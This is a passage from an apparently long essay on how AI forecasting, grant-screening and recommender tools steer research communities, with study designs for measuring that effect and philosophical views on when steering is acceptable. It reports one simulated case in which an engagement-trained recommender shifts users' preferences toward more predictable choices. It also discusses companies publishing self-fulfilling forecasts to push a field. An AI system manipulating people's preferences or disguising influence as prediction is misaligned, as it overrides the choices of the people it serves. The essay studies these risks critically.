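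- The models answered in 2025, so some had probably seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases.

The last point creates a further problem, because the models' 2025 answers stand in for whatever people might have read in early 2023. Anyone who consulted ChatGPT at that time used an older, weaker model, whose forecasts Spiro didn't have. People might have followed that model's forecasts closely without their own moving towards GPT-4o's.

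Spiro also compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's release, the community and the models overestimated the likelihood of much the same kinds of events, presumably because the models had learned from what people wrote. This resemblance disappeared after the release. On technology questions, for instance, the community overestimated by 25 points on average before the release, almost exactly as the models did, and underestimated by 8 points after it. Forecasters may have recognized the models' overconfidence and corrected for it, as Palacio-Vera's hermits would. But there were only 16 technology questions before the release and 8 after it, and the overall change could easily be due to chance.

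### Funders that act on predictions

Most funders that use AI to assess proposals use it to find suitable reviewers. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, also uses it to predict which proposals will fail. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who were involved with the system, describe it in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

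The foundation trained three language models on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores that peer reviewers had given them. Each model sorts a new proposal into a top, middle or bottom class. If all three choose the bottom class, two experienced reviewers look at the proposal, and either of them can send it on to peer review. If neither does, the proposal leaves the competition. The models see no personal information about the applicants.

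| | 2022 trial | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Restored by a reviewer | 30 | 35 |
| Removed before peer review | 86, on paper only | 63 |

In 2022 the foundation ran the system in secret alongside the normal process, so every proposal still got a full review. One proposal that the models had flagged and both reviewers had agreed to remove won a grant. The foundation funds roughly 5% to 7% of proposals, or about 30 in a round of that size, so the screening would have lost about one winner in 30. Removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about five winners.

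The lost winner was very different from the projects that usually succeed, and some peer reviewers thought its impact was too local. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warned the reviewers that the models may flag proposals because they are unusual, not because they are bad. The reviewers replied that knowing a model had rejected a proposal might bias them against it. They are supposed to correct the model's errors, but they are asked to read a proposal only because the model rejected it.

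Since 2023 the foundation has been unable to count such losses, because peer reviewers never score the removed proposals. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to retrain the models every year and to include earlier discards among the examples of weak proposals. The models would then learn to reject similar proposals from examples that no peer reviewer had scored. This is the most clearly documented case of a self-fulfilling forecast about researchers. Most of the removed proposals would probably have failed anyway, but the only evidence of how many would have succeeded is the one error in the trial.

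The benefit is modest. If three or four people review each proposal, as the foundation's current guidelines provide, removing 63 proposals saves 189 to 252 reviews. But the two extra reviewers each had to check 98 flagged proposals, adding 196 shorter checks. Many of the evaluators doubted that the system was worthwhile at this scale.

The "la Caixa" Foundation has kept its AI screening of grant applications. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the models flagged 122 of 714 applications in the 2025 round. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had argued that applicants should be able to contest a removal, but the foundation's guidelines for its 2026 call allow no appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage, a stage that probably includes the AI screening.

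A British case had fewer safeguards. CRANE, a publicly funded cybersecurity research network, offered about £580,000 in grants of up to £50,000 each, according to its *Call for Proposals* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that CRANE used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE promised to reassess every application after academics protested. If CRANE publishes the results, they will show how many of the rejected proposals people would have funded, a number la Caixa can no longer observe.

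Evidence on the accuracy of such a filter comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), in which six open-weight models scored 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the scores of the panels that made the decisions. Its correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. So the model was almost as good as a reviewer, partly because reviewers agree so little. Panel members agreed with one another more (0.38), and the model was a poor substitute for them. Yusuf suggests that models could help identify the weakest proposals, as la Caixa's do. Stronger models might do better, but measuring them by agreement with past reviewers would still favour models that reproduce those reviewers' prejudices.

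UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, is starting more cautiously. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* announces a trial in which AI will assess past applications, so that UKRI can compare the results with its original decisions. Because the trial uses past applications, it won't show how applicants respond to AI screening.

Applicants may change their proposals once they know AI will assess them. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised this concern about a similar experiment by the Estonian Research Council. She warned that researchers might start writing for the algorithm instead of presenting their ideas in the way that best helps an expert judge them. No published study appears to have checked whether la Caixa's applicants have started doing this.

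If applicants' proposals did become more alike, their use of chatbots could be the cause rather than the screening. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) summarizes a study of applications for US federal funding. In that study, proposals that relied more on language models were consistently less distinctive in content. Chatbots can also make the screening less reliable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a lower chance in papers written with it. A screening model trained on older proposals might therefore reward polished prose that no longer indicates a strong project.

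### What the records cannot separate

Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers use an AI research assistant, which forecasts that topic A will grow. A year later, 60 of the users (30%) work on topic A, compared with 90 of the 800 non-users (about 11%). The difference has at least three possible explanations.

The first is self-selection, since people who already planned to work on topic A may have been more likely to install the assistant. Looking at what users worked on before they adopted it would help, and Kusumegi and colleagues did something similar by following each author over time. But their method can't rule out the effects of other changes that happen when adoption does. A scientist who wins a large grant may hire two students, write more papers and start using a chatbot in the same month. Kusumegi and colleagues also date adoption from the first paper that shows signs of AI writing,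 so someone who is publishing a lot has more chances to be counted as a new adopter. They acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have identified a cause.

AI may also work better on topic A. If the topic has large public datasets, the assistant saves its users more time there, and they would move to it without seeing a forecast. Hao and colleagues' finding about data availability makes this a serious alternative explanation wherever AI users gather on a topic. Following the same people before and after adoption doesn't rule it out, because under either explanation they would move only after they had the tool.

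The third explanation is that the forecast itself changed people's minds. To isolate that effect, we would need to compare users of the same assistant, with the same datasets, who saw different forecasts. Comparing users with non-users could also understate the effect. If some of the 90 non-users joined topic A after reading papers by the 60 users, the forecast influenced them too, but the comparison would count their move as ordinary growth. Such spillovers become more likely as more people use the tool, until there are hardly any unaffected people left to compare with.

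La Caixa's records avoid some of these problems because the foundation knows which proposals the models flagged and what happened next. The records can show how a prediction affected a particular application, but not whether other researchers avoided unusual projects because they expected the models to reject them. For the wider research community, the arXiv access logs come closest to the data we would need. They link each visit to a user and to the search engine the user came from, but they don't record the answer the user read there.

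## Testing for steering effects before release

Before releasing a forecasting tool, developers can run an experiment in which they choose who sees which forecast. This is not possible with records of tools already in use. Most of the available methods come from work on hospitals, lenders and online platforms, and they are harder to apply to a research field, where people read one another's papers and take years to produce results.

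### Why a tool's own predictions mislead

Suppose a tool predicts whether each researcher will take up a topic within a year, and shows her the prediction. Comparing the researchers who saw "yes" with those who saw "no" doesn't show whether the predictions changed anyone's behavior, because the two groups can differ for other reasons. For example, suppose 12% of researchers who already work close to the topic will take it up whatever they are shown, compared with 2% of everyone else. If the tool predicts "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, the "yes" group will take up the topic six times as often, even though nobody has responded to a prediction.

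Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences* that classifiers are trained to sort different cases into different groups. Comparing those groups therefore becomes less reliable as the classifier improves. Comparisons based on a human expert's predictions have the same flaw.

Their remedy is to assign each person's prediction at random, ignoring everything known about her. If nobody responded to the predictions, both groups would reach about 3%, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the predictions.

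### The test and its sample size

Gower-Winter and Krempl's method covers yes/no predictions with yes/no outcomes:

1. Collect cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet.
2. Toss a fair coin for each case and issue "yes" or "no" accordingly.
3. Wait for the outcome and record it.
4. Count the four combinations of prediction and outcome.
5. Apply a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the prediction made no difference. If a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, conclude that predictions change outcomes.

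Gower-Winter and Krempl's method needs no trained model, so developers can use it while they are still collecting training data. An older method checks whether a model's hit rate changes after release. Gower-Winter and Krempl rebuilt the older method from a written description and found it less consistent than their own, although it used whole datasets and theirs used a tenth of each. The older method can also miss the effect when a model is accurate, because if only wrong predictions change outcomes, such a model rarely changes them.

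The number of cases depends on the size of the effect. Let a be the share of people who take up topic A after seeing "no", and b the share after seeing "yes". With N people in each group, the chi-squared statistic for an average trial is

χ² = 2N(a − b)² / [2(a + b) − (a + b)²]

Chance alone pushes this statistic above 3.841 only 5% of the time. Setting it equal to 3.841 and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

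Suppose 3% of researchers take up topic A after "no" and 5% after "yes". The numerator is 0.16 − 0.0064 = 0.1536 and the denominator is 0.0008, which gives a ratio of 192. N is then 3.841 × 192, or about 738 people per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe 738 people per group as the minimum for detecting the effect, but about half of all trials that size would miss a real effect, because the average result falls exactly on the threshold. Detecting the effect in 80% of trials, a common standard, requires replacing 3.841 with about 7.85 in the calculation, which gives about 1,500 people per group.

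For any fixed number of cases, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of a and b where this happens "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough when the two shares were far apart, but 10,000 were too few when the shares were nearly equal. A test in a field with 600 researchers could put 300 in each group. If the share started at 3%, the test could reliably detect only a rise to a little over 8% or more, and it would usually miss a doubling to 6%. The developers could truthfully report that they had found no steering effect, but their report would be nearly worthless as evidence that there was none.

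The same formula applies to forecasts of project success. Suppose half of a funder's projects would succeed if left alone, correct forecasts change nothing, and wrong forecasts reverse the result a tenth of the time. Then 45% of projects succeed after a randomly assigned forecast of "fail" and 55% after a randomly assigned forecast of "succeed". N is 192, and the test needs fewer cases here because the gap is ten points instead of two.

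Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset built for studying this kind of effect, so they adapted one from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion store. For part of its data, the store had chosen at random where on the page to show each item. The researchers treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position significantly affected clicks on men's clothing (p = 0.014) but not on women's (p = 0.87).

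They then drew repeated random samples to see how often the test would have found the effect in the men's data. It found the effect 9% of the time with 10,000 cases and 52% of the time with 100,000. In the women's data, it wrongly found an effect in at most 4% of samples, as it should with a 5% threshold, although the evidence that position has no effect there comes from the same test. Clicks were rare, and discarding most of the cases without one raised the detection rate at 1,000 cases from 5% to 23%. Researchers also rarely change topic, but discarding cases would not reduce the number of people who have to see a random prediction, because nobody knows in advance who will respond.

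The test also assumes that everyone responds to predictions in roughly the same way. Suppose a "yes" raises the chance of taking up topic A from 3% to 5% for half the researchers, the trackers, and lowers it to 1% for the other half, the hermits. The average would be 3% in both trial groups, and the test would detect no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when responses differ in this way, a positive result is still informative but a negative one can't establish that predictions have no effect.

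### When researchers influence one another

The calculation so far assumes that a researcher's choice does not depend on what her colleagues read. If it does, the trial's result can be wrong as well as imprecise. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) recounts Sobel's 2006 result that ignoring spillover can make an intervention look beneficial when it harms both the people who receive it and the people it reaches indirectly.

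When researchers race to publish first, a randomized trial could find that a forecast helps its readers even though it leaves everyone worse off on average. Suppose 20% of a field's researchers are first to publish some result each year. Developers show a random half of them a forecast that topic A will grow. The readers move into topic A and compete with one another, so only 18% of them publish first. They also overtake some non-readers who were already working on the topic, and the non-readers' rate falls to 14%. The trial compares 18% with 14% and finds a benefit of four points, though both rates are below the original 20%.

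*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains that a randomized trial treating half of its participants estimates the average effect of treating one person while half of the others are also treated. Developers who are about to release a forecast instead want to know how a field in which everyone can read it would differ from one in which nobody can.

They can get closer to that by randomising whole groups. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) describes a design with two stages. Experimenters first draw lots to decide what proportion of each group will be treated, and then draw lots within the group to decide who. For a topic forecast, the groups might be university departments, with the forecast going to nobody in some, to half the researchers in others and to everyone in the rest. Three comparisons then answer different questions:

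- Readers against non-readers in the half-treated departments give the direct effect of reading the forecast.
- Non-readers in those departments against researchers in untreated departments give the spillover.
- Fully treated against untreated departments give the total effect, which is the closest to a public release.

This design needs many more people. Members of a department share supervisors, equipment and seminars, so their choices resemble one another and each additional member adds less information. If groups have m members and the correlation between two members' choices is ρ, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With groups of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs about 2,900 people (147 departments) instead of 1,500.

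| Share taking up topic A, without and with the forecast | People per arm, effect found in half of trials | People per arm, effect found in 80% of trials | The same 80%, in groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 4% | 2,600 | 5,300 | 10,300 |
| 3% and 5% | 740 | 1,500 | 2,900 |
| 3% and 8% | 160 | 330 | 640 |
| 12% and 15% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

With two arms, the 3% and 5% case needs nearly 6,000 researchers, more than many fields have. A third arm for the half-treated departments would increase that number.

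Departments may also be the wrong groups. A researcher often has more contact with people in her specialty on another continent than with colleagues next door, so a forecast given to one department would spread to others. Using whole universities as the groups, with 100 participants each, would contain more of the spillover, but at the same correlation the factor rises to 5.95 and each arm needs about 9,000 people. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* mentions the compromise of assuming that spillover crosses group boundaries but weakens with social distance. Researchers can then still estimate the effect of treating everyone, though the estimate may be biased.

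Developers could instead randomise which topics have published forecasts, as in the Wikipedia trial. This needs no permission from individual researchers and matches how people would use the tool. The 202 topics in *PreScience* would give 101 per arm, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations of topic growth or more. If published forecasts draw researchers away from topics whose forecasts are withheld, the comparison counts each move twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. Even so, this is probably the most practical randomised design for a topic forecaster, because double counting makes a steering effect easier to notice.

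### Slow outcomes and false forecasts

The outcomes of a research choice can take years to appear, whereas a shop learns within seconds whether a customer has clicked. A researcher who takes up a topic this year may publish on it in two years, and it may take ten to learn whether the topic was worthwhile. Gower-Winter and Krempl list such delays among the limits of their method. Developers who wait for all the outcomes will have replaced the tool by then, but testing only the early ones gives little information about funders and hiring committees.

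Developers could shorten the wait by measuring earlier steps, such as which papers people open, which workshops they register for or which topics they name in a grant application. But an effect on an early step may disappear before it reaches the published work. The Wikipedia trial changed the wording of chemistry papers but had no detectable effect on their methods sections.

Random predictions are also often false. If only 3% of researchers would take up topic A, nearly every random "yes" is wrong. In an online shop, a wrong prediction puts a shirt in the wrong place on the page, but in research, a doctoral student might spend four years on a topic because of one. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* points out that companies have their own reasons to avoid random predictions, since noise makes their service less valuable. In lending, a full test would require assigning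 interest rates at random, which regulators don't allow.

One way to avoid this is to randomise which groups see the real forecast, without showing anyone an invented one. Half of the groups see the tool's forecast of 12%, and the others see no forecast. The difference between their outcomes estimates R(ŷ) − y₀, the steering effect of the forecast that the developers intend to publish. The test doesn't show how the field would respond to a forecast of 10% or 18%, so the developers can't use it to find the fixed point or predict what retraining will do.

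Developers could also add a little random noise to an honest forecast, telling some people 11% and others 13%. This would show how readers' behaviour changes with the forecast, but the change would be small, so the trial would need many readers. Suppose each reader follows the bandwagon response, so her chance of choosing topic A is 0.06 + 0.7ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast she sees. Forecasts of 11% and 13% lead to shares of 13.7% and 15.1%, and a reliable trial needs about 9,900 people per group, before any allowance for spillover. A trial with forecasts of 5% and 19% would need only about 200 per group, but those forecasts would be much further from the honest one.

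A trial with part of a field can also mislead about the whole. A topic that needs a critical mass of researchers may show no change when a tenth of the field reads a forecast, but grow quickly when everyone does. Rodemann and colleagues study this problem for a navigation company that tests a new routing model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. They derive an upper limit on the model's error after full release, using the number of drivers in the trial (n) and the number who changed route because of it (m). The limit becomes less informative as the response rate m/n rises, so developers learn less about everyone else when a tool changes more of its trial users' behaviour. The paper illustrates this with German labour-market records.

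The navigation company can see when a driver leaves her usual route, but nobody can see that a researcher would have chosen topic B if she hadn't read a forecast. Developers of a research tool could therefore estimate m only by comparing readers with a randomised group of non-readers. The limit applies to the model's error, not to how far the field has moved.

### Learning from predictions that people have already seen

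A developer who has already released one version of a tool may be able to test the next version without an experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* examines training a second model on past cases to predict the outcome y from a case's features x and the prediction ŷ that people saw. To test a new version of the tool, the developer replaces the old predictions with the new ones and uses the second model to estimate the outcomes.

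This fails if the old tool always gave the same prediction for the same features. Let x be a topic's growth last year, and suppose that its growth next year is really

y = 0.5x + 0.7ŷ

so the forecast has a strong effect. If the old tool forecast that growth would continue unchanged, ŷ equals x in every record, and the data show only that y = 1.2x. That fits the true formula. It fits equally well if the forecast has no effect and growth feeds itself, or if the forecast does all the work. More data of the same kind would not help, since no record contains two topics with the same history and different forecasts.

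The paper proves that developers can recover the effect in three situations. In the first, the old predictions contained some randomness, so similar cases received different forecasts. Developers can then draw conclusions about any new version whose predictions fall within the range the randomness covered.

In the second situation, the tool was more complicated than the process it predicted. Suppose the old tool forecast ŷ = x + 0.1x², and the records now fit y = 1.2x + 0.07x². If growth itself does not depend on x², the squared term must have come through the forecast, so the forecast's effect is 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7. If growth does have a small squared term of its own, this calculation gives a wrong answer, and nothing in the records reveals the mistake.

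The third is that the tool gave labels instead of numbers. Suppose it marked a topic "rising" whenever it expected growth of more than two points. Topics with expected growth of 1.9 and 2.1 points are almost the same, but only the second gets the label. If growth jumps at the cut-off, the label caused the jump. Of the three methods that don't use deliberate randomness, this is the most convincing, and funders who use score thresholds already produce such data. However, it measures the label's effect only for topics near the cut-off, unless we assume the effect is the same everywhere. Topics that are clearly rising or fading may respond quite differently.

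The researchers checked these results on US census income records, to which they added simulated responses to predictions. When the old predictions were a fixed function of the features, including them as an input made the second model worse at anticipating responses to a new tool. When the old predictions were slightly noisy, rounded, or made by a more complicated tool, the second model did about as well as one trained on the new tool's data. Its errors grew as the new tool's predictions moved away from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a tool in small steps and relearning the response each time.

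These tests require saved predictions. Most datasets include only features and outcomes, and the paper argues that they should also include predictions. For a research tool, that would mean storing which forecast each user saw and when.

The method also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own prediction. Giving a whole field a new forecaster differs from giving one researcher a new forecast because it also changes what her colleagues do. The paper shows that a model trained on real records can pick up part of this spillover when connected people resemble one another, but it doesn't offer a general solution. The method also assumes that predictions never change the features. A topic forecaster breaks this assumption within a year, when the papers it has influenced become its inputs.

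### Measuring how far a tool can move people

All these methods ask what a particular set of predictions does. A regulator or a university may want to know how much influence a tool could have if its owners used it differently. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for this. Let z(u) describe what user u does now, and z_f(u) what she would do if the company took action f, such as changing its ranking. Then

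P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here dist measures how much two behaviours differ, and E is the average over random outcomes. If z records only whether a researcher works on topic A, P is the largest share of researchers whose choice the company could change.

The formula averages the size of each person's change, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. In the example with trackers and hermits, P is at least 2% even though the randomised test detected no effect.

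Performative power also limits how much a developer could gain by steering for accuracy. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has an error at most 4LP higher than that of the performatively optimal model, where P is performative power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in behaviour. For squared error on a yes/no choice, L is 1. If a tool could change the choice of only one researcher in a thousand, steering could lower its squared error by no more than 0.004. Developers of such a small tool could use this limit to set aside the worry about steering for accuracy without looking inside the model. For a tool that could move 14% of a field, as in the bandwagon example, the limit is 0.56, which is too high to rule out a meaningful gain from steering.

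Finding P exactly would require trying every possible action, but the effect of any single action gives a lower bound, since P is the largest effect any action can have. Hardt and colleagues use the swap of the first two items in a list. Small changes to a ranking algorithm's scores can produce this swap, so P is at least as large as the swap's average effect on what people choose. The researchers applied this argument to an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement received 0.0233 clicks per view in second place and 0.0048 more in first place, an increase of about 21%.

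Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how changing the results page affects clicks in ordinary searches, without the search companies' cooperation. They built a browser extension that, at random, either left a Google or Bing results page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds, too little to notice. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

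The result Google ranked first received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44%. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half of its clicks. On pages with advertisements and shopping boxes, those additions and a one-place drop together reduced its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a company retrained its ranking on clicks, the data would therefore seem to confirm whichever of these orders it had used, just as the three fixed points in the threshold field are self-confirming. Relevance mattered too, since Google's own first result received more clicks in first place than other results did there.

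The participants were the researchers' personal contacts and not a random sample of the public. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect the next, so the changes had to stay small. The European Commission's investigation of Google included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users noticed the poorer results.

A similar extension could test tools that recommend papers or topics. Suppose 40% of a paper's readers arrive through one tool, and the paper loses 44% of those readers when it drops from first to second place. The tool's owner can then cut the paper's readership by about 18% by changing the order. Swapping two papers that the tool rates almost equally misleads nobody, so this test avoids the ethical problem of random forecasts. However, it measures clicks, not whether readers go on to start research projects.

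Records from arXiv suggest that a paper's place on one day's list can affect its citations years later. The site announces each day's papers in order of submission. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place later received a median number of citations 83% higher than papers lower on the list. Much of this was self-promotion by authors who had timed their submissions to be first, but papers that reached first place by accident still had a 44% advantage from visibility. A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, and some readers see the list in reverse. Whether a paper's place also affected what anyone chose to study is unknown. The developers of a paper recommender could test for such an effect by randomising the order of close matches and following their users' later topics.

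### Estimating shifts in interests from past use

Recommenders can change what people want as well as what they click on. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such changes before release. They train a model on logs of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose. The model infers the user's preferences at each step and predicts them at the next. They then let a new recommender interact with the model, adding each simulated choice to the user's history, to estimate how it would change the same users' preferences.

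The estimate is useful only with a standard for acceptable changes. Carroll and colleagues choose some changes that they consider harmless, called "safe shifts", and flag a recommender whose effects differ from them. They do not try to define good changes. One reference point is the user's initial preferences. Another is how her preferences would develop if the recommender showed items at random, which approximates having no recommender.

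Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Users in some regions of the preference space chose more predictably, which made them easier to please. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users towards one such region, which raised its engagement score to 7.49, against 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. It scored lower, 6.33 against 9.69, on a combined measure that also counted closeness to the safe shifts. When they penalised departures from safe shifts in training, the long-term recommender's engagement fell to 5.28 and its combined score rose to 16.05.

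In practice, developers would have only the learned model of users, which overestimated the scores of the recommenders that most needed checking. One recommender trained in simulation without the penalty had a true combined score of 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. For the version with the penalty, the estimate was close, at 15.15 against 15.52. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, so the method is better for choosing between two designs than for certifying that one of them is harmless.

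Researchers would be harder to model than these simulated users. The method assumes that developers know how preferences turn into choices, but a scientist's choice of topic depends on grants, equipment and her supervisor as well as on interest. It also treats each user separately, so it leaves out colleagues and competition for priority. Random recommendations are a poor stand-in for a field without AI, because researchers there would still hear about topics from one another. Developers could use logs from before their tool existed as the reference point, if those logs were kept.

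### Simulation as a first screen

Only in a simulated community can developers publish different forecasts to the same entire field. They can compare runs with and without the real forecast, then add a run with a false forecast that points the other way. If simulated researchers follow the false forecast as readily as the real one, the tool could turn an error into a trend. In rules-based simulations, developers can also vary the slope of the response function over its whole plausible range and check whether their retraining schedule ever produces growing swings. A schedule that does so at a slope of −1.2 needs changing, even if no one has measured the true slope.

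Simulating a trial can show developers which steering effect to look for, and in which group of people, before they ask thousands of researchers to take part in a real one. It can also show that the planned trial is too small. If a trial in a simulated field of 600 people can detect only a threefold change or larger, a trial in a real field of that size will have the same limit, and the developers can switch to randomising topics or the order of recommendations. The simulation can't rule out a steering effect, because simulated researchers vary too little and may respond to forecasts in ways that real ones do not.

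## When steering a research community is acceptable

Tests like these can show how far a tool would move a field, but not whether moving it is acceptable. In the threshold field, a first forecast of 14%, 15% or 16% eventually leaves topic A with 5%, 15% or 45% of the field. If the evidence supports all three forecasts equally well, a company that publishes one of them is deciding whether 50, 150 or 450 people in a field of 1,000 will work on topic A. Its tool will look accurate in the long run whichever forecast it picks.

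Philosophers of science disagree about whether the company may consider these outcomes when it chooses. *Performativity Untangled* (2026) lists the issue among the field's recent controversies.

### Influence as a purpose

The strictest view is that steering is never acceptable. In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard (2024) argue that models for public decisions exist largely to help people compare the costs and benefits of their options. A modeller who builds in a worst case to push people towards one option makes that comparison for them. They may end up with a policy that doesn't fit their values, and they may trust science less if they find out. In an earlier article, Winsberg and Harvard wrote that influencing outcomes "is never a legitimate purpose for a model".

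One of their examples is a prediction about a 30-day COVID-19 lockdown that the biologist Carl Bergstrom posted in April 2020. His simple model suggested that a lockdown would cut the share of people infected from 90% to 70%. In India, which had about 1.35 billion people, that would mean 270 million fewer infections and, if 2% of infected people died, more than five million lives saved. But that fatality rate was two to four times the one he had used in a newspaper article, and the lower rates would give between 1.4 and 2.7 million. The model also left out the lockdown's effects on hunger, schooling and deaths from other causes. Winsberg and Harvard do not say that Bergstrom built the model to persuade people, but they think readers could have taken it that way.

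A forecast of topic A's share also leaves out much, including which topics would lose researchers and whether topic A's results would be worth that loss. By Winsberg and Harvard's standard, a company that picks 16% because it wants topic A to grow has taken a decision away from researchers, funders and the public. None of them can contest the decision, because they think they are reading a prediction.

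*Performative paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) distinguishes four wrongs in a case like this: the company disguises an attempt to influence people as a prediction, makes a decision nobody authorised it to make, misdescribes the field, and overrides researchers who wanted a different outcome.

These wrongs disappear when someone steers openly and with a mandate. Doctors warn patients in order to change their habits, and patients go to them partly for that. Economists design auctions so that bidders will behave in particular ways, often for a government that has approved the goal. *Austinian Model Evaluation* (2023), by the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen, uses this kind of economic design to argue that changing its target can be a proper purpose of a model. A funder that announces a programme to raise topic A's share to 45% has a similar justification, since researchers know what it is trying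 to do and can object. It would lose that justification if it published 45% as a forecast instead.

A ban on forecasting for the purpose of influence is harder to apply when every available forecast changes the outcome. If the company chose 16% by tossing a coin, it would have no purpose in choosing that number, but topic A would still grow to 45%. Ortmann discusses a similar problem in climate policy. Some researchers describe climate change as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by continuing to emit whatever the others do. Governments that believe this have a reason to keep emitting, and if they do, the description comes true. The evidence also allows for more hopeful models, in which cooperation develops over repeated dealings or cleaner energy brings countries other benefits. Ortmann concludes that when researchers can't avoid making such a choice for other people,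 some choice must be justifiable.

I find this argument convincing for the threshold field, but it holds only if the forecaster knows that the forecast is self-fulfilling. A developer who only suspects that topic A has a tipping point could use Ortmann's reasoning to defend a forecast she preferred for other reasons.

Even if the company built readers' responses into its model, it would still have to choose which forecast to publish, because the model would show that 5%, 15% and 45% would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues propose auditable criteria for this choice, which would at least give researchers something to contest.

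### Influence beyond merit

Van Basshuysen (2025), in *Performative Power in Science*, objects to a prediction having more influence than its quality justifies, not to influence itself. He borrows the term "performative power" from Hardt and colleagues, but applies it to a single prediction or model and measures it by how far publication moves the outcome from what it would otherwise have been.

Three factors give a prediction this power:

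- **Reach** is how many people learn of the prediction, and which people.
- **Acceptance** is how far they believe it and act on it.
- **Relevance** is how much it matters to them and to what they might do.

A prediction changes a community only if people see it, believe it, and are able to act on it. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar changes nothing if it reaches only people who would never buy one, even if they believe it. To illustrate roughly, suppose half of a field's researchers see a forecast about topic A, 40% of those believe it, and 10% of the believers are free to change topic. The forecast then moves 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%, of the field.

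Google Scholar is currently a better test of this framework than tools that predict discoveries. It is already in wide use, while *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes scientists' adoption of those tools as still largely a matter of speculation. Google Scholar's ranking also works as a forecast of which papers a searcher will find useful. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2025) calls such systems essential tools for discovery, so its reach is very large. Acceptance is probably high as well, since the browser-extension experiment on Google's main search engine found that people tend to click whatever it puts first. Relevance is high for a researcher deciding what to read and cite, but lower for one choosing a topic.

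It is harder to say whether Google Scholar deserves this influence. Dunivin and Smaldino suspect that its ranking favours highly cited papers too much, perhaps because safe results draw few complaints. Google doesn't publish the details of how the ranking works, so outsiders can't check. Van Basshuysen concedes that it is often hard to tell when influence exceeds merit, and his framework doesn't include a practical test.

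Van Basshuysen calls a single poor prediction with great influence a "monopoly". His example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Supporters of austerity around the world cited it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in its method. By then other economists had published similar results, which probably added to the paper's influence. Van Basshuysen calls many similar poor predictions that together have great influence a "tyranny of the majority". Topic forecasters could easily form one, because their developers train them on the same published papers.

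Removing such a concentration can increase steering. If one influential but careless forecast has kept researchers away from a promising topic, better forecasts will draw more of them to it. Van Basshuysen would welcome that effect, but a developer trying only to minimise steering would avoid it.

His standard could rule out a careless company, but it doesn't settle which of the three futures to choose for topic A. He judges a forecast partly by whether it matches the outcome after people have read it, and 5%, 15% and 45% all pass. Where people disagree about which effects are desirable, he suggests that scientists could follow aims that the public has endorsed democratically, or act as the public's representatives. By default, a company that sells forecasts has neither democratic endorsement for its aims nor the authority to represent the public.

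He would hold forecasters responsible for the quality of their forecasts and for harms they could foresee. He would hold universities, journals, the press and political institutions responsible for how much power a forecast gains. This gives researchers several places to take a complaint about topic A, though each institution could leave the matter to the others.

### A forecast as a shared plan

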